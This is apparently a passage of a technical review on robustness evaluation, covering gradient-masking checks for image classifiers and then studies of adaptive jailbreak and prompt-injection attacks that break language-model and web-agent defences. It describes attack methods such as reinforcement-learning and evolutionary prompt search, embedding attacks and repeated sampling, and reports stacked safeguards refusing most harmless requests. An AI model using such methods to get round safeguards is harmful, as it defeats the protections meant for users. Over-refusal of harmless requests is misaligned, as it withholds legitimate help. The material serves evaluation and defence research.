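An evaluator who uses PGD to plot accuracy against ε has to run it again for each value of ε. An attack that looks for the smallest successful change, such as FAB, gives the whole curve at once. The number or size of PGD's steps must grow with ε, or the curve will flatten for any model once the steps can no longer move pixels as far as ε allows.

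These tests miss gradients that mislead the attack only close to the original image. Adversarial interpolation has such gradients, yet PGD always succeeded against it once the limit on perturbation size was removed.

### Inspecting the search

Carlini and colleagues write that white-box attacks on CIFAR-10 at the usual perturbation limit generally converge within 100 or 1,000 iterations, though they cite one case that needed a million. Doubling the iterations shows whether an attack has converged, but it may have converged to a poor solution. GAIRAT passed this test. Hitaj and colleagues note that 200 iterations with very small steps hardly lowered its accuracy, although multiplying the logits by 10 did lower it. A model whose gradients are all zero also passes, because extra iterations change nothing.

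Counting zeros catches that model but misses gradients that are present and wrong, as in the earlier three-class example at α = 10.

A sweep over α can find such cases if its range is wide enough. A range from 0.01 to 100 was enough for GAIRAT, but the level sets model needed an α of about 0.001. An evaluator also learns little from a sweep about masking that has another cause. For example, rescaling the logits removed only part of the overestimate for the defence that assigns images to the nearest of several fixed points.

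Carlini and colleagues also recommend running the attack on a similar model without the defence, where accuracy should fall to about zero. This test would have exposed the weak Carlini-Wagner attack in the temperature experiments of Xuan and colleagues.

### Measuring convergence

Two measures describe how the search went on each image, without needing a second attack for comparison. The first-order stationary condition, or FOSC, estimates how much further the loss could rise from the point $x^{(k)}$ where PGD stopped:

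$$\mathrm{FOSC}(x^{(k)}) = \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \big\langle x + \delta - x^{(k)},\, \nabla_x L(x^{(k)}) \big\rangle$$

The angle brackets mean that we multiply matching entries and add up the results. If we ignore the ends of the colour range, the maximum has a simple form:

$$\mathrm{FOSC}(x^{(k)}) = \varepsilon\,\|\nabla_x L(x^{(k)})\|_1 - \big\langle x^{(k)} - x,\, \nabla_x L(x^{(k)}) \big\rangle$$

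For example, PGD might attack a two-pixel image with a limit of 8 levels and brighten both pixels by 8. If the gradient there is 0.03 for one pixel and −0.01 for the other, FOSC is 8 × 0.04 − (0.24 − 0.08) = 0.16. The pixel with the positive gradient contributes nothing because it is already at its best value for the attack. The other pixel contributes all 0.16 because it should be 8 levels darker than the original instead of 8 levels brighter.

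A low FOSC normally means the attack converged. But FOSC is also zero when the gradient is zero, so a model with complete underflow gets a perfect score. FOSC also depends on the size of the gradient, so it is hard to set one threshold for models with different logit scales.

Step-wise gradient cosine similarity, or SGCS, measures whether the gradient keeps pointing the same way during an attack. If $g_i$ contains the signs of the gradient at step $i$, then for one image

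$$\mathrm{SGCS} = \frac{1}{k(k-1)} \sum_{i \ne j} \frac{\langle g_i, g_j\rangle}{\|g_i\|_2\, \|g_j\|_2}$$

and the evaluator averages this over the images. When no entry is zero, the cosine is $2a - 1$, where $a$ is the share of entries with the same sign at both steps. A value of 0.2 means that 60% of the signs agree on average, and a value of 0 means that they agree no more often than coin tosses. Low similarity suggests a rugged loss surface, although large steps can also lower it by taking the attack to places where the gradient really is different.

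### A training method that sometimes masks gradients

Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, used both measures to study a problem that appears in some training runs and not in others. TRADES minimises

$$\mathrm{CE}(f(x), y) + \beta \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \mathrm{KL}\big(f(x),\, f(x+\delta)\big)$$

where KL measures how far the predicted probabilities for the altered image differ from those for the original. Like logit pairing, the second term rewards a network for giving similar outputs on both images.

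They trained networks on CIFAR-100 that differed only in their random seed. They used ten-step PGD on validation images to choose which saved version of each network to keep, and AutoAttack for the final test. Two of the networks compare as follows.

| Test | Regular network | Unstable network |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 53.63% | 55.93% |
| PGD, 10 steps | 24.41% | 28.72% |
| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | 23.93% | 19.24% |
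| Auto-PGD, DLR | 21.28% | 18.85% |
| FAB | 21.67% | 19.20% |
| Square Attack | 24.26% | 12.15% |
| AutoAttack | 20.27% | 10.42% |

A developer who relied on clean accuracy and PGD would choose the unstable network, although it is only half as robust under AutoAttack. Square Attack, which uses no gradients, was the weakest of AutoAttack's four attacks on the regular network but the strongest on the unstable one. The stronger gradient-based attacks closed part of the gap, but Square Attack still beat the best of them by almost seven points.

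Li and colleagues called a network unstable if its accuracy under PGD was at least eight points higher than under Square Attack. They trained ten networks for each combination of settings at a fixed learning rate of 0.1. The table shows how many were unstable.

| β | Batches of 128 images | Batches of 256 | Batches of 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | 10 | 7 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

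Seven of the 10 networks trained with the study's default settings, β = 3 and batches of 256, were unstable. The rate among published TRADES models may differ. Instability was rarer on CIFAR-10, where one of six networks was unstable at β = 1 and none at β = 3. Lowering the learning rate during training, at the default β and batch size, gave no unstable networks in three runs. At β = 1, lowering the rate didn't help, and the three networks averaged 28.80% accuracy under PGD and 4.82% under AutoAttack. The study's definition of instability could also miss some cases, because a network that resisted Square Attack as well as PGD would count as stable.

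PGD accuracy gave little sign of the change during training. In one unstable run, it moved only slightly around epoch 102 (an epoch is one pass through the training images), while FOSC rose sharply and SGCS fell. In some later epochs, the network classified adversarially altered training images more accurately than unaltered ones.

Li and colleagues attribute the masking to how TRADES makes its training examples. It alters each image to push the model's outputs away from those for the original image, instead of away from the correct label. When they made the examples with ordinary PGD and kept the rest of the method, the average gap between accuracy under PGD and under AutoAttack fell from 14.7 points in unstable runs to 4.2, about the same as in regular runs. Clean accuracy was also lower, at 50.3% compared with 53.4% for regular TRADES.

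Some networks recovered without help after a large update to their weights. Li and colleagues imitated this by adding random noise to the first ten batches of the next epoch whenever FOSC passed a threshold. They also didn't save networks from epochs with a high FOSC. With the seeds that had produced unstable networks, the new networks averaged 19.99% under AutoAttack, practically the same as regular networks. FOSC is useful here because it adds little computation during validation, while running Square Attack after every epoch would take far longer.

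### Indicators of attack failure

*Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021) turns several of these warning signs into six automatic checks and links each one to a fix.

| Indicator | When it fires | Suggested repair |
|---|---|---|
| Unavailable gradients | The gradient is zero throughout, or computing it causes an error | Use BPDA or avoid the unstable calculation |
| Unstable predictions | Tiny random changes to the image alter the loss by 10% or more on average | Average the gradient over random draws |
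| Silent success | The search passed through an adversarial example but returned a failed image | Return the best point found |
| Incomplete optimisation | The last ten steps account for at least 1% of the total improvement in the loss | Take more or larger steps |
| Transfer failure | The image fools the simplified model under attack but not the real defence | Include the whole defence in the attack |
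| Unconstrained attack failure | The attack fails even with no limit | Change the loss |

For unstable predictions, the evaluator computes the loss $L_0$ at the image and $L_1, \dots, L_s$ at $s = 100$ nearby points, all within a Euclidean distance of 0.001 on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1. The indicator fires when

$$\min\left(1,\; \frac{1}{s}\sum_{i=1}^{s} \left|\frac{L_0 - L_i}{L_0}\right|\right) \ge 0.1$$

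Silent success is a programming error that an evaluator can mistake for gradient masking. An attack with this error returns the last point of its search even if an earlier point fooled the model. Pintor and colleagues found the error in the PGD code of four widely used libraries (Foolbox, CleverHans, ART and Torchattacks).

Before running the full attack, the evaluator checks ten images for unavailable gradients and unstable predictions, since either would make the attack pointless. The next three checks run after the attack, on every image. If the checks reveal no problem but the attack still fails, the evaluator tries an unlimited attack on ten images.

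Pintor and colleagues applied the method to seven defences whose original evaluations were flawed, using 100 test images for each.

| Defence | Accuracy, original attack | Accuracy, repaired attack | Main alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | 95% | 1% | Unavailable gradients, unconstrained failure |
| K-winners-take-all | 67% | 9% | Unstable predictions, silent success, incomplete optimisation, unconstrained failure |
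| Random image transformations | 32% | 0% | Unstable predictions, silent success, incomplete optimisation |
| Ensemble of diverse networks | 48% | 0% | Incomplete optimisation, unconstrained failure |
| Detector of unusual responses | 77% | 1% | Incomplete optimisation, unconstrained failure |
| JPEG compression | 74% | 1% | Unavailable gradients, transfer failure |
| Extra class for rejected images | 75% | 3% | Incomplete optimisation, unconstrained failure |

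All seven flawed evaluations set off at least one alarm. Two sound evaluations, one of an ordinary network and one of an adversarially trained network, set off none. The seven were known failures, so this result is weaker evidence that the alarms would catch undiscovered flaws. Two sound cases are also too few to estimate the false alarm rate.

On K-winners-take-all, the repaired attack still set off two of the alarms. The attack could indeed be improved, since Tramèr and colleagues had brought accuracy close to zero with one that averaged over ten times as many shifted copies of the image.

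An alarm from the unlimited attack is the least certain sign of masked gradients. The attack raised one for all six published robust models that Pintor and colleagues tested with Auto-PGD, and they concluded that none of the evaluations was reliable. The alarm was justified for MMA, because Auto-PGD left 47% or 49% accuracy, depending on the loss, while AutoAttack leaves about 40%. But the alarm was raised on more of the ten images for a model trained with 500,000 additional images than for MMA. That model kept 59% and 55% accuracy in the same test, and AutoAttack leaves 59.53%, so there was no sign of an overestimate at the usual limit. With no limit, Auto-PGD's large first steps may push pixels straight to black or white, where the gradient gives little information about the original image.

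### Planting an adversarial example

All of these checks look for symptoms on a model whose true robustness is unknown. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, instead change the model so that an adversarial example certainly exists, then see whether the attack finds it. For each test image, the procedure is:

1. Keep every layer of the defended network except the last.
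2. Sample 999 random points inside the permitted region around the image, and one point at a corner of that region.
3. Train a new last layer with two classes, so that it puts the image and the inner points in one class and the corner point in the other.
4. Rescale the new layer so that its logits cover the same range as those of the original network.
5. Run the original attack and record whether it finds a permitted change that alters the predicted class.

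The corner point guarantees that each image has an adversarial example. The attack's score is the share of images on which it finds any adversarial example, and Zimmermann and colleagues set the pass mark at 0.95. Step 4 matters for the failures in this report because an attack that underflows on the original logits should also underflow in the test.

The evaluator also runs a random attack with a similar number of queries. If the random attack often succeeds, the test is too easy to show anything. Moving the decision boundary closer to the planted point makes the test harder, but an attack that works well on the real defence could fail a test that is too hard.

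For defences that reject suspicious images, an attack has to pass two versions of the test. One plants an example that the detector accepts. The other reverses the detector's answers and plants an example that the detector originally rejected. An attack that ignores the detector might pass one version but is unlikely to pass both.

Zimmermann and colleagues tested the original evaluations of thirteen defences, all of which had been broken by later attacks or were broken by the team itself. Eleven evaluations failed, including that of a defence by Sarkar and colleagues that nobody had broken before. The attack used in that evaluation found an adversarial example for only 4% of the test images, which led the team to a bug that let the network's normalisation statistics change during the attack. After the team fixed the bug and raised the number of PGD steps from 20 to 75, the attack got a perfect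 score on the test. On the real defence, the corrected attack lowered accuracy from the reported 60.15% to 1% or less.

The two flawed evaluations that passed the test did so for different reasons. For the majority vote among networks of different precision, the attack pushed each image away from the class the defence had predicted, even when that prediction was wrong, so it sometimes corrected the defence's mistakes. The planted test couldn't reveal this because its two-class model classifies every input correctly before the attack. For feature scattering, the test was too easy because the random attack succeeded on more than 75% of images.

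Adversarial interpolation was among the eleven, even though it had shown none of the usual signs of masking. Planting an example can therefore catch an inadequate attack that the simpler comparisons would miss.

The two-class test can miss a problem related to logit scaling. On GAIRAT, cross-entropy spreads the attack across several wrong classes. The test has only one wrong class, so the same attack would probably pass. DLR needs at least three classes, so an evaluator who uses it must change the loss for the test, which then checks a slightly different attack.

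### AutoAttack's warnings

In September 2021, AutoAttack's developers added automatic checks for cases in which the standard version may be unsuitable or insufficient, according to a copy of its documentation on Ecosyste.ms, a catalogue of open-source software. Pintor and colleagues describe these checks as text warnings about problems such as randomness and zero gradients. They also describe a separate flag on RobustBench, which marks an evaluation as potentially flawed when accuracy is lower under Square Attack than under the three gradient-based attacks.

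The RobustBench flag would catch the unstable TRADES network, on which Square Attack was by far the strongest attack. Pintor and colleagues point out that the flag can't catch every flawed evaluation, because finding adversarial examples without gradients is harder and takes more computation. None of the three warnings would address DUCAT's problem, where AutoAttack used the wrong definition of success. A warning does not correct the robust accuracy figure, so the evaluator still has to build a better attack.

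### How much a passed check is worth

Carlini and colleagues call their list "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a complete evaluation. They expect that some completely ineffective defences would satisfy every item, and they note that some of the strongest defences don't satisfy them all.

Two of the thirteen flawed evaluations passed the planted-example test, as did nine of the thirteen stronger attacks that later broke the same defences. A strong attack was therefore about 4.5 times as likely to pass as a weak one. If a reader initially gave a new evaluation a one in ten chance of being sound, a pass would raise that to about one in three. This estimate is rough because the sample is small and consists of defences that failed.

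Passing several checks is weaker evidence against gradient masking if they can all miss the same problem. More iterations, more restarts and a comparison with a single-step attack all keep the same loss and logit scale, so an attack on GAIRAT can pass all three checks without revealing a problem caused by either. A sweep over α, a margin loss and a black-box attack would each change a different part of the search. Even if all of these agree, another attack within the same threat model may find adversarial examples they missed.

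## Do tests of language-model defences make the same mistakes?

Many tests of language-model defences do make the same mistakes. Developers often use old attacks or too short a search, which makes the defences look stronger than they are. These defences mainly guard against jailbreaks and prompt injections. A jailbreak is a request worded to get a model to give help it should refuse. In a prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in something the model reads for its user, such as an email or a web page. Evaluators usually report the attack success rate, so a low figure favours the defence.

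Attacks on language models have to search differently because the models read tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and an attack can't move from one token to another in small steps. The best-known gradient attack, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), uses the gradient to suggest replacement tokens and then tries them out. By default it makes 512 queries at each of 500 steps to tune 20 tokens. There is also usually no equivalent of ε, because the attacker can write almost anything. The practical limit is effort, such as queries, computing time or hours of work.

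Success is also harder to establish. A person or another model has to judge whether an answer is harmful, whereas a classifier's output only has to be compared with the correct label. Judges can mistake harmless answers for harmful ones and harmful answers for harmless ones, so a test can also make a defence look weaker than it is, not just stronger. Most models also pick each token at random according to their predicted probabilities, so the same request can get a refusal on one try and a harmful answer on the next.

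### Twelve defences and four kinds of attacker

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, attacked twelve defences, most of which had reported success rates near zero. The defences work in four ways:

- Three change the prompt. Spotlighting marks the text that the model should trust, Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, and RPO adds an optimised protective prompt.
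- Circuit breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign train the model on examples of attacks.
- Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Model Armor are separate detectors that block suspicious text.
- Two depend on something the attacker isn't supposed to know. Data Sentinel asks a model to repeat a secret key while ignoring the suspect text, and raises an alarm if it fails. MELON runs an agent a second time on a dummy task, and raises an alarm if the agent takes the same actions.

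Nasr and colleagues chose from four kinds of attacker for each defence. The first was gradient search, which they consider unreliable on text and used only against RPO. The second was a model trained by reinforcement learning, which was given the method section of the defence's paper. It had 32 sessions per target, with five attempts per session and a score after each attempt, and training adjusted its weights towards what had worked. The third was an evolutionary form of random search, in which a language model rewrote earlier attempts, with at most 800 queries. The fourth was people, more than 500 of whom entered an online contest with $20,000 in prizes.

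Against RPO, reinforcement learning attacks succeeded 98% of the time and gradient search attacks 96%. Reinforcement learning also succeeded every time against circuit breakers and StruQ. Against Data Sentinel, it made the model do the attacker's task instead of the user's with over 80% accuracy, about the same as with no defence. Attacks on MetaSecAlign succeeded 2% of the time with a fixed set of injections and 96% of the time with the evolutionary search.

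The other seven defences were tested on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office and travel tasks for agents. The table gives attack success rates with two underlying models, first for AgentDojo's own fixed attack and then for the search.

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, fixed | GPT-5 Mini, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
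| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

The fixed attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even with no defence, so any defence tested against it on that model would get a perfect score. PIGuard resisted attack best with Gemini, but the agent completed only 39% of ordinary tasks, down from 74%.

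Nasr and colleagues conclude that the prompt-based defences offer no improvement over an undefended model. However, Spotlighting may have helped on GPT-5 Mini, where attacks succeeded 47% of the time with it and 75% without it. Each figure comes from a single search on about 80 cases, and they note that results vary a lot between runs.

People were still the strongest attackers. The contestants and the search both attempted 29 scenarios. Together, the contestants broke all 29, while the search broke 69%. The comparison is uneven, because many contestants tried each scenario and the search ran only once. Of the three contestants who attempted all 29, one broke 75% and the other two broke fewer than the search did.

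Automatic scoring could also be misleading. Against StruQ, the attacker model learned to raise its score by repeating a string many times, which did not test the defence. The team checked all its successful attacks by hand.

Nasr and colleagues argue that adaptive testing of language-model defences is "strictly worse" than it was in adversarial machine learning a decade earlier. Many developers try only a fixed list of known attacks, and those who run a search often use GCG or a similar method unchanged, with little computing time. Image researchers had PGD, an automatic attack that needed little computation and beat anything a person could do by hand. No attack on text is as dependable.

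Tramèr and colleagues found that almost no image defences had adaptive tests in 2017, so the historical comparison makes image research look better than it was. The stronger complaint is that developers of language-model defences are repeating mistakes that image researchers had already documented.

The twelve defences also leave out one important type, which fixes an agent's plan before the agent reads any untrusted text, so an injection can't change the plan. Nasr and colleagues skipped these defences because the attack would be certain to fail in most of their scenarios. However, such defences suit only a limited range of tasks.

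### Circuit breakers and the choice of optimiser

One of the twelve had already failed a different test. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024) trains a model so that its internal representations change sharply when it starts to produce harmful text, which disrupts the answer. Its developers tested it against a very strong attack. A language model turns each token into a vector, called an embedding, and this attack adjusts the vectors directly, with no limit on the change. The attack succeeded on 15.7% of harmful requests for a Mistral model and 9.6% for a Llama 3 model.

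An unlimited attack ought to succeed almost every time, so these low figures were a warning. Schwinn and Geisler (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, made three changes to the attack:

1. They replaced plain gradient descent with steps that use only the sign of the gradient, as PGD does, and kept the same learning rate.
2. They started from a meaningful instruction instead of a row of identical letters.
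3. They generated an answer after every five steps, 20 in all, and counted the attack as successful if any of them was harmful.

| Attack | Mistral with circuit breakers | Llama 3 with circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 15.7% | 9.6% |
| New optimiser and starting point | 57.2% | 51.7% |
| Same, with 20 answers per request | 100% | 100% |

The original attack was very sensitive to its learning rate. In plain gradient descent, step length depends on the size of the gradient, so a poorly scaled loss can stall the search or make it overshoot. Signed steps avoid this problem. The new starting point also helped, so the switch to signed steps may not account for the whole rise from about 10% to over 50%.

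Schwinn and Geisler concede that the embedding attack is unrealistically strong against a proprietary model, because the attacker needs the weights. They recommend it mainly as a sanity check. In this case it correctly indicated a weakness, since Nasr and colleagues later succeeded with ordinary text.

### Web agents

Adaptive attacks have since been used against agents that browse the web. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, placed pop-ups on copies of ten real websites. Each pop-up had harmless-looking text and a button that led to a fake login page, a permission request or a download. An attack succeeded if the agent typed into the login form, granted the permission or started the download before the defence raised an alarm.

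They tested one agent that receives only screenshots and one that also receives a list of the page's buttons and fields, with 180 pages for each. In the adaptive version, a language model rewrote the pop-up using a description of the defence and the defence's responses, with at most ten tries per page. The table shows four of the defences.

| Defence | Screenshots and page elements, fixed | Same agent, adaptive | Screenshots only, fixed | Same agent, adaptive |
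|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.3% | – | 92.0% | – |
| WARD-2B (detector) | 87.0% | 92.0% | 91.5% | 96.1% |
| SnapGuard (detector) | 15.9% | 80.6% | 24.3% | 78.3% |
| DeAction (checks each action) | 70.4% | 74.1% | 60.9% | 88.3% |
| Worked examples in the prompt | 90.9% | 95.2% | 36.9% | 69.8% |

Adaptive attacks succeeded about 92% of the time with either agent, averaged over all the defences. But most of the defences had already failed against the fixed pages, so adaptation explains only a small part of that average. Adaptation mattered most for SnapGuard, whose alarms on the fixed pages came almost entirely from a check of the screenshot's visual complexity.

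The fixed test could also be misleading. Several of the same defences had cut the attack success rate to nearly zero on an older set of pop-ups with an explicitly stated malicious purpose.

Zhang and colleagues then retrained WARD-2B on their own attack pages. The attack success rate fell to zero, but false alarms on harmless pop-ups rose from 1.1% to 38.9% for one agent and 76.7% for the other. The comparison figures for the original detector come from the fixed pages, so the zero is weak evidence of how the retrained version would perform against an attacker who adapts to it. The study also used a small open model as the agent and used the same model in place of DeAction's original guard, which may have weakened that defence.

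### Layers of safeguards

Companies often stack several safeguards, hoping that one will catch what another misses. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) put seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, a small open model, and attacked them separately and together, using 100 harmful requests and three independent runs. Their main attack was a genetic search that recombined ready-made sentences around each request. Their second attack used a language model to read the target's reply and rewrite the prompt. The genetic search evaluated a median of 720 candidates per request, compared with 24 for the second attack.

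With no safeguard, the genetic search succeeded on 74% of attempts. A guard model, a separate network that classifies prompts and answers, cut this to 3%, while the best of the other six safeguards cut it only to 65%. The second attack succeeded on 19% of attempts against the guard model, even though it had a thirtieth of the budget and did far worse than the genetic search against every other safeguard. An evaluator who used only the genetic search would not have found this weakness, even with a larger budget.

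Another safeguard, a filter for improbable text, blocked every prompt with a machine-generated suffix and none of the fluent prompts.

Testing the safeguards separately also made the stack look stronger than it was. The separate results for the six safeguards other than the guard implied that 47% of attempts would get past all six, but 57% did when the search attacked them together. With the guard included, only 2.3% succeeded, but the full stack refused 83% of harmless requests from the same benchmark, compared with 8% for the model without safeguards.

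On Llama 2, which refuses more readily, none of 300 attempts broke the full stack. Alotaibi and Ahmed describe this only as finding no success within the search budget. The stack also refused every harmless request they tried.

### Settings that can change the verdict

The measured success rate can depend more on the choice of judge than on the choice of attack. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, tested eight attacks on three small open models with 50 harmful requests. One attack translates the request into a less common language and translates the answer back. Its success rate was 96.0% under a judge that checks only for refusal phrases, 62.7% under a trained classifier and 2.7% under a language model that scores how specific and convincing the answer is. One model only translated the request in 31 of its 50 answers. No judge was always the strictest.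 For an attack based on fictional scenes, the success rate was 0% under the classifier and 37.3% under the language model.

Judges can also be inconsistent. When Alotaibi and Ahmed sent their judge the same prompt twice, its verdict changed in 4.7% of cases. The judge was a safety-trained model and sometimes refused to give a verdict, mostly on successful attacks. Counting those refusals as failed attacks would have lowered the attack success rate by seven to nine percentage points for most safeguards.

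More attempts raise an attack's chance of success, as more restarts do in an image attack. An attack with a 1% chance per attempt has about a 60% chance of succeeding at least once in 90 independent attempts. Nguyen and colleagues gave one attack a single response per request and another up to 25, and the success rates were 32% and 64%. With at most five responses each, the first attack's rate rose to 66% and the second's fell to 16%. The second attack was also cut from five separate searches to one, so the number of responses doesn't explain the whole reversal.

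An evaluator can also draw several outputs from one finished prompt. In *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025) ran GCG for 250 steps and compared drawing one output with drawing 50.

| Model | 1 output | 50 outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 20% | 87% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37% | 79% |
| Llama 2 7B, trained to recover after starting a harmful answer | 4% | 52% |
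| Llama 3 8B with circuit breakers | 2% | 11% |

With one sampled output, Gemma looks more robust than Llama 3.1, but with 50 it looks less robust. Sampling takes little computation, since one GCG step uses about as much as 92 outputs. In the experiments, moving computation from optimisation to sampling raised attack success by up to 37 points without increasing the total. The circuit-breaker result shows that more sampling can't make up for an unsuitable attack. Reinforcement learning broke that defence every time.

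*An Empirical Study of Multi-Generation Sampling for Jailbreak Detection* (2026) reports that most of the increase from repeated sampling comes from the first moderate number of samples. But each extra output also gives the judge another chance to make a mistake. Nguyen and colleagues asked Llama 2 each of their 50 requests 100 times without a jailbreak. The refusal-phrase judge counted a success on every request and the language-model judge on half of them, while an informal check by hand found successes on about 42%. With a single response per request, all three automatic judges had reported 0%.

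Sampling temperature also affects the result. When Beyer and colleagues drew 1,000 outputs per request from Llama 3.1 at different temperatures, again without a jailbreak, success peaked near a temperature of 1. At lower temperatures the model repeated its usual refusals, and at higher ones it soon became incoherent. Even at a temperature of zero, a test isn't exactly repeatable. Alotaibi and Ahmed found that 6.3% of answers changed between runs, because processing prompts in different batches changes the rounding.

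When the input is continuous, step size matters as it does for images. *SPIRIT* (2025) attacked models that take speech as input and found that attacks with larger steps failed more often. Against one model, the attack needed 600 to 800 steps to reach 80% success, so a 100-step test would have made that model look much safer.

### Does logit scale matter in generative models?

Sampling temperature also scales a language model's logits. This changes what users receive when the model samples its output, whereas scaling a classifier's logits never changes its answer. An evaluator can search for adversarial prompts at any scale but has to test them at the temperature the real system uses.

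It is less clear whether unusually large or small logits can hide a generative model's weaknesses from an attack. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* studied this effect only in text classifiers. The nearest evidence comes from *Gradient-based Jailbreak Images for Multimodal Fusion Models* (2024), which attacked models that convert images into tokens. That conversion has no useful gradient, so the attack replaced it with a small network that predicts the tokens. This network gave nearly all the probability to one token, so the gradients for all other tokens vanished. Raising its softmax temperature from 1 to 6 increased the attack's success rate from 12.9% to 71.3%, but the rate fell to 46.8% at a temperature of 8.

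The failure and the fix both resemble those for image classifiers with very large logits. But this softmax is part of the attacker's approximation, so the result doesn't show that the scale of a model's own output logits can mislead an attack.

The scale of the output logits may matter less for GCG. The attack is targeted, since it raises the probability of a chosen opening to the answer, and large logits do not make the gradient of a targeted loss vanish if the software computes it properly. Scale could still change how much each token of that opening influences the search, because tokens that are already almost certain contribute little to the gradient. Running the same search at several scales and testing the resulting prompts on the unchanged model would show whether scale affects the result.

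### What budget is realistic?

Nasr and colleagues do not limit the attacker's resources because they want to know whether a defence works, not how hard it is to break. They would accept a defence that takes more computation to break than current technology can deliver, as in cryptography, but not one that a cluster of graphics cards could break in a day. Defenders can fairly object that few real attackers have unlimited computing time and a full description of the defence. Nasr and colleagues grant that detectors are easy to install and stop some unskilled attackers.

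*Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) takes the argument about attackers' resources further by proposing a success rate that gives less credit to attacks that use more queries. Alotaibi and Ahmed describe their tests as harder than the ones the safeguards' developers had set, and do not present their results as corrections to the original papers.

The objection is weak for most of these defences, because the attacks needed few queries. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, the search by Nasr and colleagues took a median of 13 queries to find its first success without a defence, and between 14 and 46 with one. These medians exclude the scenarios where the search failed. The web-agent attack had at most ten tries, and the attack that got past the guard model evaluated about 24 candidates per request.

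The defences held up better on GPT-5 Mini, where the search failed on 19% to 53% of the defended scenarios even with 800 queries. Nasr and colleagues predict that running several searches in parallel would break most of these too, but a service that suspends accounts after repeated alarms might stop such an attacker much earlier.

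## What does a fair comparison of defences require?

A fair comparison requires attacking every defence, and the baseline it is meant to improve on, equally hard and within the same limit. Running one attack on all of them is not enough, since PGD with cross-entropy overstated GAIRAT's robustness far more than that of standard adversarial training. Researchers have tried running a fixed set of varied attacks on every model, and using programs that search for the attack that suits each one.

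### AutoAttack

The fixed set that most image researchers use is AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein built from four attacks with preset parameters:

1. Auto-PGD, which adjusts its own step size, makes one run of 100 iterations with cross-entropy.
2. Auto-PGD makes nine more runs of 100 iterations with the targeted DLR loss, one for each of the nine wrong classes with the highest logits. On CIFAR-10, that is every wrong class.
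3. FAB looks for the smallest change that reaches each of the same nine classes.
4. Square Attack tries up to 5,000 random changes and uses only the model's scores.

Each attack runs only on the images that earlier attacks failed to break, so an image counts as robust in the final figure only if every attack fails on it.

The four attacks have different weaknesses. Badly scaled logits can make the cross-entropy attack fail, but not the DLR or FAB attacks, and Square Attack doesn't need gradients. The table gives the accuracy under each attack for four models, three trained on CIFAR-10 and one on handwritten digits.

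| Model | Cross-entropy | Targeted DLR | FAB | Square Attack | All four | Developers' figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 55.28% | 53.10% | 53.45% | 59.43% | 53.08% | 56.43% |
| Adversarial interpolation | 71.40% | 37.54% | 38.99% | 66.88% | 36.45% | 68.7% |
| K-winners-take-all | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% | 52.4% |
| Level sets, digits | 99.10% | 94.16% | 95.26% | 90.86% | 90.85% | 97.35% |

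Targeted DLR was the most reliable of the four attacks. On every deterministic model, it brought accuracy to within 12 points of the best single attack's result. The largest gap was 59 points for FAB, 70 for Square Attack and 89 for cross-entropy.

Croce and Hein's first large test of AutoAttack covered more than 50 models from 35 papers. Of the 49 deterministic models, 48 were less robust than their developers had reported, 13 of them by more than ten points and eight by more than 30. On the remaining model, AutoAttack came within 0.03 points of the published figure, which came from 180 restarts of PGD with 200 iterations each. Randomised defences needed a modified version of AutoAttack that averages 20 gradients at each step, and accuracy fell by more than ten points in seven of nine tests.

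Testing with AutoAttack also changed the ranking. Adversarial interpolation had the highest published accuracy of the CIFAR-10 models tested at 8/255, but its accuracy under AutoAttack was lower than that of the 2017 model by Mądry and colleagues.

### RobustBench

RobustBench uses AutoAttack to rank defences. Croce and colleagues run the test themselves, so a developer can't weaken it by choosing poor settings. A new entry needs a public paper and the trained weights, which can stay private. A developer who hasn't yet sent the weights can get a temporary entry, marked as unverified. If another attack reduces accuracy more than AutoAttack does, the leaderboard lists that lower accuracy too.

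The rules exclude three kinds of defence:

- **Models with zero gradients**, such as those that round the input. Gradient attacks fail on them, black-box attacks are usually weaker, and BPDA needs a suitable approximation for each defence.
- **Models that behave randomly.** Averaging over random draws doesn't always produce a strong attack, and robust accuracy has a different definition when the answers vary between runs.
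- **Models that run an optimisation for every input.** Computing a gradient through the optimisation is difficult or very expensive, and evaluators usually have to combine several hand-made losses.

Croce and colleagues accept that these rules may bias the leaderboard and say they will relax them if reliable standard tests appear. AutoAttack can also misjudge defences that follow the rules. K-winners-take-all satisfies all three, yet AutoAttack's estimate of 18.50% was far too high. Running Square Attack 30 times instead of once lowered it to 7.40%. This case prompted RobustBench to add a warning flag about Square Attack, with the flag's threshold set at 0.2 points. DUCAT, which AutoAttack also misjudged, seems to meet all three rules.

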